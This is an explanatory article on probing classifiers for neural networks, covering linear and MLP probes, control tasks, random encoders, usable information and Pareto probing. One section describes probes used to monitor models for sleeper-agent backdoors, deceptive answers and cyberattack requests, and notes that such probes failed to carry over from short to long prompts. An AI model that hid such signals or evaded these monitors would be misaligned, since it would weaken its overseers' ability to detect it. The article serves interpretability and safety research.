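# Interpreting probing classifiers: task difficulty, probe complexity and learning curves

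## What is a probing classifier, and what does its score measure?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a property of an input from a neural network's internal activations, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The property may be grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or may concern a whole text, such as whether a statement is true. Researchers use probes because activations are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. If a probe can predict the property on inputs outside its training data, the activations contain some information about it. Researchers have disagreed for years about how much more one can conclude, and much of the disagreement depends on details of the procedure.

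### The procedure

1. Run the network, with its weights frozen, on every input in a labelled dataset.
2. Store the activations at one chosen layer. This vector is the network's representation of the input.
3. Pair each vector with its label.
4. Train the probe on most of the pairs.
5. Score the probe on the pairs held back.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues on Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model. They ran true and false statements through the model, stored the activations of its intermediate layers, and trained a linear classifier to tell the true statements from the false ones. With some processing in between, a classifier on layer 12 correctly classified 94% of a test set of unambiguous truths and lies.

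A text yields one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so whoever trains the probe has to pick one token's vector or average over all of them, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does for its linear probes. The network is frozen so that the probe measures it without changing it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison is imperfect because a probe, unlike a thermometer, learns. It has its own parameters, and with enough of them it can memorise its training examples, so it is scored on examples it has not seen.

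In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes the score as a function of the probe, the network and the data used to train each. People tend to report the score as a fact about the network alone, but it may also change with the probe or either training dataset.

### Linear probes and multilayer perceptrons

The standard probe is linear. For each class it computes one weighted sum of the numbers in the representation h, and a function called softmax turns the sums into probabilities that add up to 1:

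p(class | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights per class, and b has one constant per class. The smaller standard BERT model (introduced below) produces vectors of 768 numbers, so with 45 classes W has 34,560 entries. With two classes, the probe is ordinary logistic regression. Training such a probe is a convex problem, as Alain and Bengio note, so any local minimum is also a global one.

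A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, puts one or more hidden layers between the vector and the classes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) write the version with one hidden layer as softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)), where g replaces negative numbers with zero. With their default of 1,000 hidden units, the example above needs 813,000 weights, not counting the constants.

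An MLP probe's extra weights let it combine coordinates in ways that no weighted sum can. Suppose a property holds whenever two coordinates of the vector have the same sign. A weighted sum with a cut-off can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, while a small MLP can classify all four. So a linear probe can fail on a property that the vector encodes. But when an MLP probe succeeds, it may have done much of the computation itself.

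### Accuracy, loss and information

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples for which the class the probe rates most probable is correct. If the probe gets 878 of 1,000 right, its accuracy is 87.8%. Belinkov uses this figure to ask whether such an accuracy is high or low, and we can't tell from the number alone. For example, if 90% of the examples belong to one class, a probe that ignores the representation and always predicts that class scores 90%.

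Cross-entropy loss also takes the probe's confidence into account. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, the loss on that example is −log₂ p bits, and the loss on a dataset is the average. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and full confidence in the right answer costs nothing. Take two probes that both classify every example of a two-class task correctly, one giving the right label a probability of 0.51 each time and the other 0.99. Both have an accuracy of 100%, but their losses are 0.97 and 0.01 bits. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains probes to recover the input token from each layer, reports both measures. (Most software gives the loss in nats, one nat being about 1.44 bits.)

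Entropy is the average loss of an ideal guesser who knows only how common each label is. For two equally common labels it is 1 bit, and for a split of 90 to 10 it is 0.47 bits. The mutual information between the label and the representation is how much this entropy falls once the representation is known. If true and false statements are equally common and a probe reaches a loss of 0.3 bits, the representation holds at least about 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits of information about truth. This is a lower bound because a better probe might reach a lower loss, and it is approximate because the test set is finite. Belinkov notes that training a probe can be viewed as estimating mutual information.

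A linear probe's score can be a very bad estimate of how much information a layer contains about a label, as Alain and Bengio found with image classifiers. In ResNet-50, linear probes on the pixels misclassified 99% of validation images, while probes on the last block of layers misclassified 31%. Yet the last block cannot contain more information than the pixels about, say, whether a photograph contains a lion, because each layer computes its output from what came before (the data processing inequality).

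The network could only lose information about its input, but it made the remaining information easier to use by rearranging it until a weighted sum could pick out the classes. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the same file. The bytes contain more information, but a person who had to read them would not recognize the lion in time to escape.

### Three grammatical tasks and four kinds of vector

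Much of the debate about probing has focused on English grammar, and the same three tasks appear repeatedly. The sentence "The guard watches the door" can serve as an example.

In part-of-speech labelling, the probe takes the vector of one word and predicts its tag, which here is noun for "guard" and verb for "watches". Hewitt and Liang use the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked.

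Grammarians link each word to the word it depends on, called its head, and each link has a type. In dependency arc labelling, the probe receives the vectors of two words known to be linked, such as "door" and "watches", and has to name the type of link, here "object".

In dependency parsing, the probe has to find the head of every word without being given the links. "Guard" and "door" both attach to "watches", each "the" attaches to its noun, and "watches" is the root, with no head inside the sentence. The usual score is the share of words with the correct head. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) run all three tasks in *Pareto Probing*. Hewitt and Liang use dependency edge prediction, a less constrained task in which the probe picks a head for each word separately and the picks need not form a tree.

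The vectors in these experiments come mostly from four sources, all of them now old:

- ELMo (2018) is a recurrent network that reads a sentence in both directions and gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it.
- BERT (2018) also produces contextual vectors, using a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.
- fastText (2017) is non-contextual, so "watches" gets the same vector in the sentence above as in "two cheap watches".
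- A one-hot vector has one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. It records which word it is and nothing more.

The one-hot vector is a useful baseline even though it encodes only the word's identity. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can often predict the part of speech from the word alone.

### From word vectors to deception monitors

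Linear probing resembles an older practice in neuroscience, where researchers train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person is perceiving or thinking about. Belinkov traces the first probing studies in language research to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on non-contextual word vectors. In 2016, Shi, Padhi and Knight probed a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned, since it had none built in, unlike some earlier systems. Alain and Bengio proposed the same idea for image networks that year and called their classifiers "probes".

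*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, places the method's most productive years between 2016 and 2019. During that time, researchers catalogued the properties that classifiers could find in many networks. Doubts about these findings soon followed, and in 2019 Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks, which keep the words but assign the labels at random, to see how much a probe could achieve by memorising.

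More recently, probes have been used to monitor models for hidden behaviour, deception and misuse. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues used linear probes on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden behaviour. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to detect deceptive answers. Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues describe the work behind them. Probes are attractive because they cost less than having a second language model read every conversation, which may double the bill. The first model already produces the activations a probe needs when it processes the prompt.

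The procedure still resembles that of 2016. A probe is trained with cross-entropy loss on hidden states from a middle layer, with a yes-or-no label for each prompt, and the system steps in when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. The probes have become more complex, though. To detect statements that a model believes to be false, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that range from logistic regression on single layers to a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once.

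### Predictable, extractable, used

Researchers have used the same probing score to support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that the property is *predictable* from the representation, meaning that a probe of the stated kind does better on held-out inputs than it could without the representation. A score clearly above a sensible baseline supports this claim, but it doesn't show what information the probe is using. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out that a hypothetical probe that finds grammatical categories with 85% accuracy may be recognising words and getting the categories as a by-product.

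Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a small proof that accuracy cannot show whether a probe's output depends only on the property it is meant to measure. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. One probe outputs T and another outputs T + 0.5N. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to every review that praises the service and 0 or 0.5 to every other review, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. However, only the second probe's output changes when someone edits a review to add or remove praise for the food.

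A stronger claim is that the property is *extractable*, meaning that a probe needs little data or little complexity to predict it well. Extractability is a matter of degree, and one probe's accuracy on one dataset is a single measurement. The literature has blurred the difference between the two claims. Belinkov collects examples that equate good probing accuracy with the "quality" of a representation, "readable" information in it, or "extractability", often without defining these terms. For instance, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik wrote in 2016 of testing for extractability by testing classification accuracy. As the terms are used here, that accuracy establishes only that the property is predictable.

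Comparing probe scores across properties is also risky. Shen and colleagues recovered the speaker from a speech model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. They decline to conclude that the speaker matters more to the model, because the two scores are not on a common scale. Belinkov writes that absolute claims about quality seem difficult to make, but he thinks relative claims about how extractable a property is are possible with better controls and measures.

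The strongest claim is that the network *uses* the property, so that its output would differ if the property were missing from the representation. A probe's score cannot establish this, because the probe is trained separately from the network and scoring it does not involve the network's original task. A probe would also find what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information, which remains from earlier processing but which no later layer uses. A linear probe's simplicity does not guarantee that it will pick out only the features the network relies on, although some early authors hoped it would. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for large language models, states that "Decodability is not causality." To test whether the network uses the property, an experimenter has to alter the representation and observe the effect on the output.

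Researchers have also overstated what low scores show. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema took low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the information. Adi and colleagues were more careful and allowed that the property might be present in a form that is of no use. But a low score from a linear probe does not show that the form is useless, because the network's later layers are nonlinear and may extract information that the probe cannot, as in the sign example above.

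Whether a probe must show that the model uses some information, or only that the information is present, depends on the probe's purpose. Barez and colleagues accept probes as detectors of sleeper agents because detection only requires the information to be present. Someone running such a detector doesn't need to know whether the model uses the signal, provided the signal is still present on the inputs that arrive in practice. That condition can fail, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones.

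## Does a high score show that a representation encodes the property?

A high score does not by itself show that the network worked out the property, which is what researchers usually want to conclude. The probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it may have worked out the property itself instead of just reading it off. A part-of-speech probe, for example, may have memorised each word's usual tag.

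### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang draw the labels of a control task at random, so no network could have learned them. For part-of-speech labelling, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for every word in the vocabulary.
2. Attach that tag to the word wherever it occurs, whatever the sentence around it.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same representations to predict the random tags.
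4. Score it on held-out sentences.

"Watches" might become a preposition, in both "The guard watches the door" and "two cheap watches". The random tags follow the frequencies of the real ones, so a common tag stays common. Since no rule connects a word to its random tag, knowing one word's tag doesn't help predict another's, and the probe can only guess at words missing from its training sentences. For the task of finding each word's head, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign every word one of three rules, which attach it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

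Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang computed it for the first layer of ELMo, with almost 40,000 training sentences. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one for finding heads. The bilinear probe scores every pair of words with a single matrix. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

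| Probe | Parts of speech: real | Control | Selectivity | Heads: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe and the MLPs are almost equally accurate on parts of speech. But the MLPs also get about 93% of the random tags right, so their 97.3% on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. A probe this good at memorising might reach a similar score on any representation that identifies the word. The linear probe's score is better evidence, although it too got 71.2% of the random tags right. This is probably possible with only 45 weighted sums because ELMo gives similar vectors to the same word in different sentences and a few very frequent words make up much of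 any text.

Control accuracy measures how much the probe can memorise when it has no alternative, and the probe may have memorised much less on the real task. A selectivity of 26 points therefore does not mean that 26 points of the accuracy came from the representation and the other 71.2 from memory.

Selectivity can still guide the design of a probe. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer of the smaller MLP from 1,000 units to 10, its selectivity on parts of speech rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity. On heads, the MLP with two hidden layers remained more accurate than the bilinear probe even after Hewitt and Liang tuned both for selectivity (92.8% against 91.0%). A bilinear probe therefore seems unable to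 extract some of ELMo's information about heads, and someone who used only the most selective probe would miss it.

The probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one, and the linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected two separate features, a plural ending and a name, and combined them into a category that the representation did not contain. They base this hypothesis on reading the errors of ten probes of each kind.

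### Random encoders

A control task trains a probe on the network's output with randomised labels. One can also train the probe with the real labels on the output of a random encoder, which is a network with untrained weights. If the probe scores as well on the random encoder's output as on the trained network's, the score is no evidence that the network learned the property in training.

A probe can score almost as high on an untrained encoder as on a trained one. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's non-contextual word vectors through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the output labelled 96.3% of parts of speech correctly. The same probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The untrained network has learned nothing about how words combine, but its output still mixes information about the word and its neighbours in a fixed way. With enough labelled sentences, a probe can learn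 which output patterns go with which tag. Zhang and Bowman had already found in 2018 that trained and untrained networks scored almost the same on this task, though the trained networks scored higher when the probe had less training data.

A comparison of selectivity suggests that ELMo's second layer encodes information about parts of speech, even though the probe's accuracy there (96.6%) is barely higher than on the random encoder (96.3%). Selectivity is this accuracy minus the probe's accuracy on random tags, which was 65.2% on the second layer and 75.7% on the random encoder. This gives the second layer a selectivity of 31.4 points, against 20.6 for the random encoder. The second layer makes it harder to identify the word but no harder to find its part of speech, so the probe must be relying on something besides the word's identity. ELMo's first layer has a higher accuracy than the second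 (97.2%) but a selectivity of only 26.0, so its small lead may come from words being easier to recognise there.

Random encoders matter for large language models too. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave time series, such as motion-sensor readings, to three models that accept both text and images. Each series was supplied as digits and as a plot. When asked directly for the class, the models reached average F1 scores between 0.150 and 0.261 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, with a maximum of 1). Linear probes on the same models reached 0.611 to 0.672.

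A probe on an untrained copy of Llama, one of the three models, reached 0.583. Most of the gap between probing and prompting therefore doesn't depend on anything Llama learned in training, although the gap appears to show that the models encode far more about time series than their answers show. When Schumacher and colleagues supplied only the digits, the probe on the untrained copy scored slightly higher than the probe on the trained model. When they supplied only plots, the probe on the trained model scored about 0.68, while the probe on the untrained copy did no better on any of the six datasets than always picking the most common class. The untrained baseline therefore undermines the claim that Llama encodes time series when given digits, but strongly supports it when given plots. Schumacher and colleagues tried only one set of random weights, which makes the small differences uncertain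 but hardly affects the large one.

### Neighbouring words

Contextual vectors contain traces of the surrounding words, and a probe can use these as well. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how exact these traces are. ("Linear context" means the words before and after in the sentence and is unrelated to linear probes.) They trained a small MLP to predict, from the vector of one word, the word a fixed number of places to its left or right, out of a vocabulary of 8,282.

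On BERT's best layers, the probe predicted the next word correctly 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time. Its accuracy was 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. On BERT's input layer, where vectors do not yet depend on context, accuracy for neighbours was between 6% and 12%, about the same as guessing a neighbour from the word itself.

Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that anyone who claims to have found syntax should first rule out what they call the context-only hypothesis, that the probe uses only the identities of the neighbouring words. For example, if a probe can tell from BERT's vector for "door" that the two preceding words are "watches the", it may learn from its training labels that "door" is the object. The probe would then have learned the grammar itself, using only word identities from BERT.

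The usual baselines do not rule out the possibility that a probe works out the grammar from neighbouring words stored in the representation. Non-contextual vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so a contextual representation could beat them just by storing some. Control tasks test whether a probe can memorise a random tag for each word. Since these tags do not depend on the neighbours, a probe can be highly selective and still get all its grammatical information from the neighbours. A random encoder is a better baseline because its output does contain information about them. But the trained network may only preserve that information in a form that is easier for the probe to use, without having analysed the sentence.

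The hypothesis also suggests a different interpretation of a well-known result. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues found that BERT's lower layers mattered most for parts of speech and its higher layers for more complex structure, as if BERT carried out the steps of a traditional language-processing program in order. Kunz and Kuhlmann recovered a word's immediate neighbours best from layers 2 and 3, and words two or three places away best from layers 5 and 6. The apparent order of steps could therefore reflect how much of the surrounding sentence each layer preserves.

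These results make the hypothesis plausible but do not show that it is true. Kunz and Kuhlmann did not compare a parser trained on the neighbours that their probe recovered with one trained on BERT's vectors. The probe also recovered words three places away poorly, so it is doubtful that such a parser would find distant heads. They point out, however, that a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, would often work just as well as the exact one.

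### Does it make sense to ask what a representation contains?

Suppose a probe does recover the neighbouring words and apply rules that it learned in training. Has it extracted syntax from the representation or learned syntax itself? Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that there is no such distinction to draw. Write S for the sentence together with the position of the word in question, R for the word's vector and T for its label. I(T; R) is the mutual information between label and vector. The argument has two premises:

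1. The network computes R from S alone, and processing cannot add information. So I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).
2. A contextual network gives a different vector to every word in every sentence, so in principle one could work out S from R. So I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R).

It follows that I(T; R) = I(T; S), which means the vector contains exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. This holds for every layer of every contextual network, including an untrained one. Asking whether BERT's vectors "contain" syntax is therefore uninformative, because the answer would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different vectors.

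Pimentel and colleagues also argue that there is no reason to restrict a probe, and that one should choose whichever predicts best. A probe's expected loss equals H(T | R), the entropy that remains once R is known, plus a penalty for the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A better probe has a smaller penalty and so gives a closer estimate of I(T; R). Hewitt and Liang would rate a powerful MLP lower because it can memorise, whereas Pimentel and colleagues would prefer it if it had the lower loss on held-out data.

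*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* reports an average entropy reduction of 88% for parts of speech and 80% for dependency labels. If the argument is right, the missing 12% and 20% are due to ambiguous sentences or an imperfect probe, not to anything particular to the network.

By the data processing inequality, a network whose only input is the sentence cannot add information about the label. This holds even for BERT, which learned from billions of words and presumably brings some of that knowledge to each new sentence. Mutual information describes what an ideal guesser could do if it already knew how labels depend on sentences, and therefore knew English grammar. Nothing BERT has learned could help such a guesser, so mutual information doesn't reflect the knowledge a network contributes.

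The claim about unique vectors is false for non-contextual vectors such as those of fastText. It is very plausible for contextual networks, because a list of 768 numbers can take so many values that two sentences would rarely produce the same one. It isn't strictly guaranteed, because computers round numbers. Kunz and Kuhlmann write that BERT's encoding of the context is clearly not lossless, but their small probe's failure to recover a word doesn't show that the word can't be recovered.

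Most large language models process text from left to right, so for them the claim holds only for the words so far. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but the model's vector for "man" cannot contain this information because the words that reveal it come later.

The argument also assumes that a representation "contains" a property to the extent that the two share mutual information, which is its weakest point. By that standard, a string of letters contains the full syntax of the sentence it spells. People who probe a network usually want to know whether it has put the information into a form that makes the property easy to predict. Kunz and Kuhlmann, who otherwise side with Pimentel and colleagues, accept that restricted probes can show how easy a task is to learn from a representation.

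### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal guesser with a limited one. They first fix a family V of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. H_V(Y) is the lowest expected loss that any member of V can reach in predicting Y without seeing X. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected loss that any member can reach when it does see X. The usable information, or V-information, that X provides about Y is the difference:

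I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it is the number of bits by which the representation lowers the best cross-entropy a linear probe can reach. It can't be negative, because the definition requires that members of V be able to ignore X. The arrow in the notation shows direction, since X may be very useful for predicting Y within V while Y is of little use for predicting X.

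Processing can raise usable information, as the two-sign example from the previous section shows. Let X be two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y be "yes" when they have the same sign. Without X, the best prediction is 50–50, with a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe given X can do no better, because any weights that lower its loss on some sign combinations raise it at least as much on the others. The usable information for linear probes is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

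If a layer of the network then multiplies the two numbers, the product is +1 whenever the signs agree, and a linear probe on the product can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero. Usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while mutual information stays at 1 bit because X already determined Y.

Xu and colleagues use an encrypted message to make the same point. With a public-key cipher such as textbook RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, and different messages produce different ciphertexts. Someone with unlimited time could encrypt every possible message until one matched the ciphertext. The ciphertext therefore determines the message, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be. But for an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer and no key, the ciphertext of a long message is practically useless. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it makes nearly all of it usable.

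This answers the argument of Pimentel and colleagues without denying either of their premises. Two contextual networks may have the same mutual information with the label and still differ in how much of it a linear probe can use, so it makes sense again to compare a trained network with a random encoder, or one layer with the next. The recommendation to use the most powerful probe also no longer follows, because replacing a linear probe with a large MLP changes V, and the new score estimates a different quantity.

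However, someone has to choose V, and the same two representations may rank differently under a different choice. In some cases the purpose determines the choice. An engineer who plans to monitor a model with a linear probe needs to know what a linear probe can use. For someone who wants to understand the network itself, the natural family would be whatever the later layers can compute, but no standard probe matches that. The definition also refers to the best member of V, while an experimenter has only the member found by training on a limited number of examples.

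Usable information also does not show where a prediction comes from. If a probe identifies the word and recalls its usual tag, it is using information about the part of speech, and the measure counts all of it.

### Conditional probing

*Conditional Probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows that comparing the score of a probe trained on a layer with the score of one trained on non-contextual word vectors can miss information that the layer adds to what the word alone reveals.

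Suppose a label has two parts worth 1 bit each, one of which depends on the word and the other on its context. A probe can recover the first part from the word vector. From a deep layer, it can recover the second part but no longer the word's identity. The probe gets 1 bit from each, so the layer appears to add nothing to the word vector, even though a probe given both could predict the whole label.

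Conditional probing therefore gives the probe the baseline B in both cases and adds the representation R in only one of them:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

In the example, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In practice, an experimenter trains one probe on the word vector and another on the word vector joined to the layer's vector, then subtracts the second probe's loss from the first's. Hewitt and colleagues used non-contextual word vectors as the baseline and found that parts of speech remain accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested. This fits the results for ELMo's second layer, where a loss of word identity seems to have hidden a gain in grammatical information.

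The method controls only for what the experimenter puts into the baseline. The word's own vector does not show which words surround it in the sentence, so this test does not rule out the context-only hypothesis. Addressing that hypothesis would require adding the neighbours' vectors to the baseline, and the test would still not control for words further away.

### Word identity, prompt and corpus in 2026

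These problems persist in work on current models, and experimenters have tried several ways to address them. To separate grammatical categories from word identity, Shen and colleagues use an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction by using linear regression to predict the network's activations from a list of known features. They fit the probe with all the features, then remove one group at a time and measure how much more of the variation in the activations goes unexplained. If the activations reflected syntax only through word identity, removing the syntactic features while keeping the word features would not increase the unexplained variation.

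Removing the syntactic features did harm in both BERT and speech models, although removing the word features did more. Shen and colleagues conclude that syntax makes a separate contribution. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because their syntactic features include word position and sentence length as well as the word's part of speech and place in the syntax tree. A network could encode position without encoding any grammar, and the experiment does not separate the two.

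The text of a prompt can make a probe's score misleading, just as the identity of a word can. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly unkind or otherwise awkward premise. The model answered 58 and responded to the other 42 with a question or a similar diversion. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted which it would do. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes, with chance at 0.5) was 0.63 at the input and peaked at 0.866 in the upper half of the network.

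The probe could easily have overfit, because it had 8,192 numbers per prompt and only 100 prompts. Jalal-Kamali scored it only on prompts it hadn't been trained on, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onward, the probe scored higher with the real labels than in any shuffled run. But shuffling can't expose a confound, because it breaks the labels' link to the wording of the prompts as well as their link to the model's plans.

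Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. This probe predicted the large model's behaviour with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, which is 0.22 above chance and about 60% of the main result's margin of 0.366. He attributes this to the requests that led to questions being more ambiguous, and argues that any competent model represents ambiguity.

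The remaining gap of about 0.15 is probably not due to chance, though with 100 prompts each score could easily be off by about 0.04. The gap may reflect the large model's tendency to ask a question, or, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges, the large model may just represent the prompt in more detail. A model of the same size that behaves differently would be a better control, since it would presumably represent the prompts in as much detail.

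A third confound is the origin of the data. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict a writer's proficiency in a foreign language from a text. They used 6,049 texts from nine collections in seven languages, five types of probe, and seven models that turn texts into vectors. They scored the probes with a weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement.

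When training and test texts came from the same mixture of collections, the probes scored 0.587 on average. When Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan instead held back one whole collection at a time and tested the probes on it, the average fell to 0.379. A classifier that used only the length of the text and the average lengths of its sentences and words scored 0.446 on the mixture and 0.336 on held-back collections. The probes' advantage over this classifier therefore shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

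A possible reason is that 775 of the 806 texts in the Italian collection belong to just two of the five levels. A probe can therefore predict the level fairly well by detecting Italian, or the typical topics of an Italian exam, rather than the quality of the writing. An ordinary split into training and test texts doesn't reveal this shortcut, because it works equally well on both sets. A control task based on random labels wouldn't reveal it either, since the shortcut depends on a real pattern in the data.

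Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned the peculiarities of the collections rather than proficiency in general. This probably explains most of the fall in the score, but other causes may have contributed. The classifier based on lengths also did worse on held-back collections, although it had no access to topics or vocabulary. The collections differ in how people rated the texts, and a kappa tends to be lower when nearly all the test texts fall in one or two levels. Even a probe that had learned proficiency itself would have scored somewhat lower on held-back collections.

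## Why do easy tasks fail to tell representations apart?

A probe can solve most items of an easy task just by recognising the word, so two representations can get almost the same score even if they differ greatly in what they encode about grammar. Suppose a share s of the test items can be solved by recognising the word, and the probe gets all of these right with either representation. Suppose also that it solves 90% of the remaining items with one representation and 50% with the other. The accuracies are then s + 0.9(1 − s) and s + 0.5(1 − s), so they differ by 0.4 × (1 − s).

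| Share that the word settles | Accuracy, better representation | Accuracy, worse representation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 98.6% | 93.0% | 5.6 points |
| 68% | 96.8% | 84.0% | 12.8 points |
| 20% | 92.0% | 60.0% | 32.0 points |

One representation is better by the same amount in all three rows, but because of a ceiling effect, its measured lead shrinks as more of the items can be answered from the word alone. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the 5.6-point gap but would not widen it.

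Such a small lead is also easy to lose. Contextual vectors often encode the word's identity less clearly, as ELMo's second layer seems to do, so a probe may miss some of the items that the word would have settled. When s is 0.86, the better representation falls behind if its probe misses more than about 6.5% of those items. When s is 0.68, the threshold is about 19%. When s is 0.20, the better representation stays ahead even if its probe misses all of them.

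### A dictionary as a baseline

The first two values of s in the table come from *Pareto Probing*, in which Pimentel and colleagues tested how well a simple lookup, with no network, does on the usual grammatical tasks. For part-of-speech labelling, the lookup gives each word the tag it had most often in the training data, and gives unseen words the most common tag overall. It labelled 86% of English test words correctly.

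For dependency arc labelling, the lookup first searches the training data for the same pair of linked words. If "door" never depended on "watches" there, it falls back on the usual label for "door", then the usual label for "watches", and finally the most common label overall. The lookup labelled 68% of the English arcs correctly.

Some of these answers are correct only by chance. If "watches" is a noun in 60% of its occurrences, the lookup always tags it as a noun and is right 60% of the time, even though the word alone does not determine the tag. The true value of s is therefore lower than the lookup's accuracy, and the ceiling is somewhat less severe than it appears from the table.

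Pimentel and colleagues conclude that these easy tasks hide how much syntax contextual representations encode. They propose using a harder task and comparing representations across many probes of different complexity.

### Four measures of complexity

Two of their measures apply to linear probes and depend on the weight matrix W. The rank of W is the number of independent weighted sums the probe uses. A rank-1 probe reduces the vector to a single number and chooses the class from that, while a rank-5 probe uses five numbers. To limit the rank to at most r, one can build W as the product of two smaller matrices, the first of which compresses the vector to r numbers.

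The nuclear norm measures how large W is by summing its singular values, the factors by which W stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A matrix with singular values of 3 and 1 has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 4, while a matrix with ten singular values of 0.1 has rank 10 and a nuclear norm of 1. A probe using the second matrix would therefore be more complex by rank but less complex by nuclear norm.

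Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm changes smoothly with the weights, so one can add it to the training objective as a penalty:

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖∗

The first term is the loss on the training examples, where hᵢ is a representation and tᵢ its correct label. The second is the nuclear norm multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty on a large matrix. Pimentel and colleagues varied λ from about 0.001 to 8 and also trained probes without the penalty.

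The other two measures work for any probe, including MLPs, because they test how much the probe can memorise. In the label-shuffled measure, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, trains the probe on them and records its accuracy on the same data. A probe that gets 90% of the shuffled labels right has a high capacity to memorise.

This resembles a control task, except that two occurrences of "watches" can receive different random tags and the score is training accuracy.

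The fully shuffled measure also scrambles the words of the training text before the network processes it. This removes regularities that make real sentences easier to memorise. On English parsing, probes memorised much less of the scrambled text than of real sentences with shuffled labels.

### The Pareto frontier and its area

Each trained probe has a complexity and an accuracy, so we can plot it as a point. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto optimal probes for a representation form its frontier, which shows the best accuracy possible at each complexity. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under that frontier.

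Suppose three probes on representation A have nuclear norms of 80, 200 and 280 and accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.78. The third is more complex and less accurate than the second, so it is excluded. If the complexity axis runs from 0 to 400, the area is 0.60 × 120 for complexities from 80 to 200, plus 0.80 × 200 for those from 200 to 400. Dividing this by 400 gives a hypervolume of 0.58.

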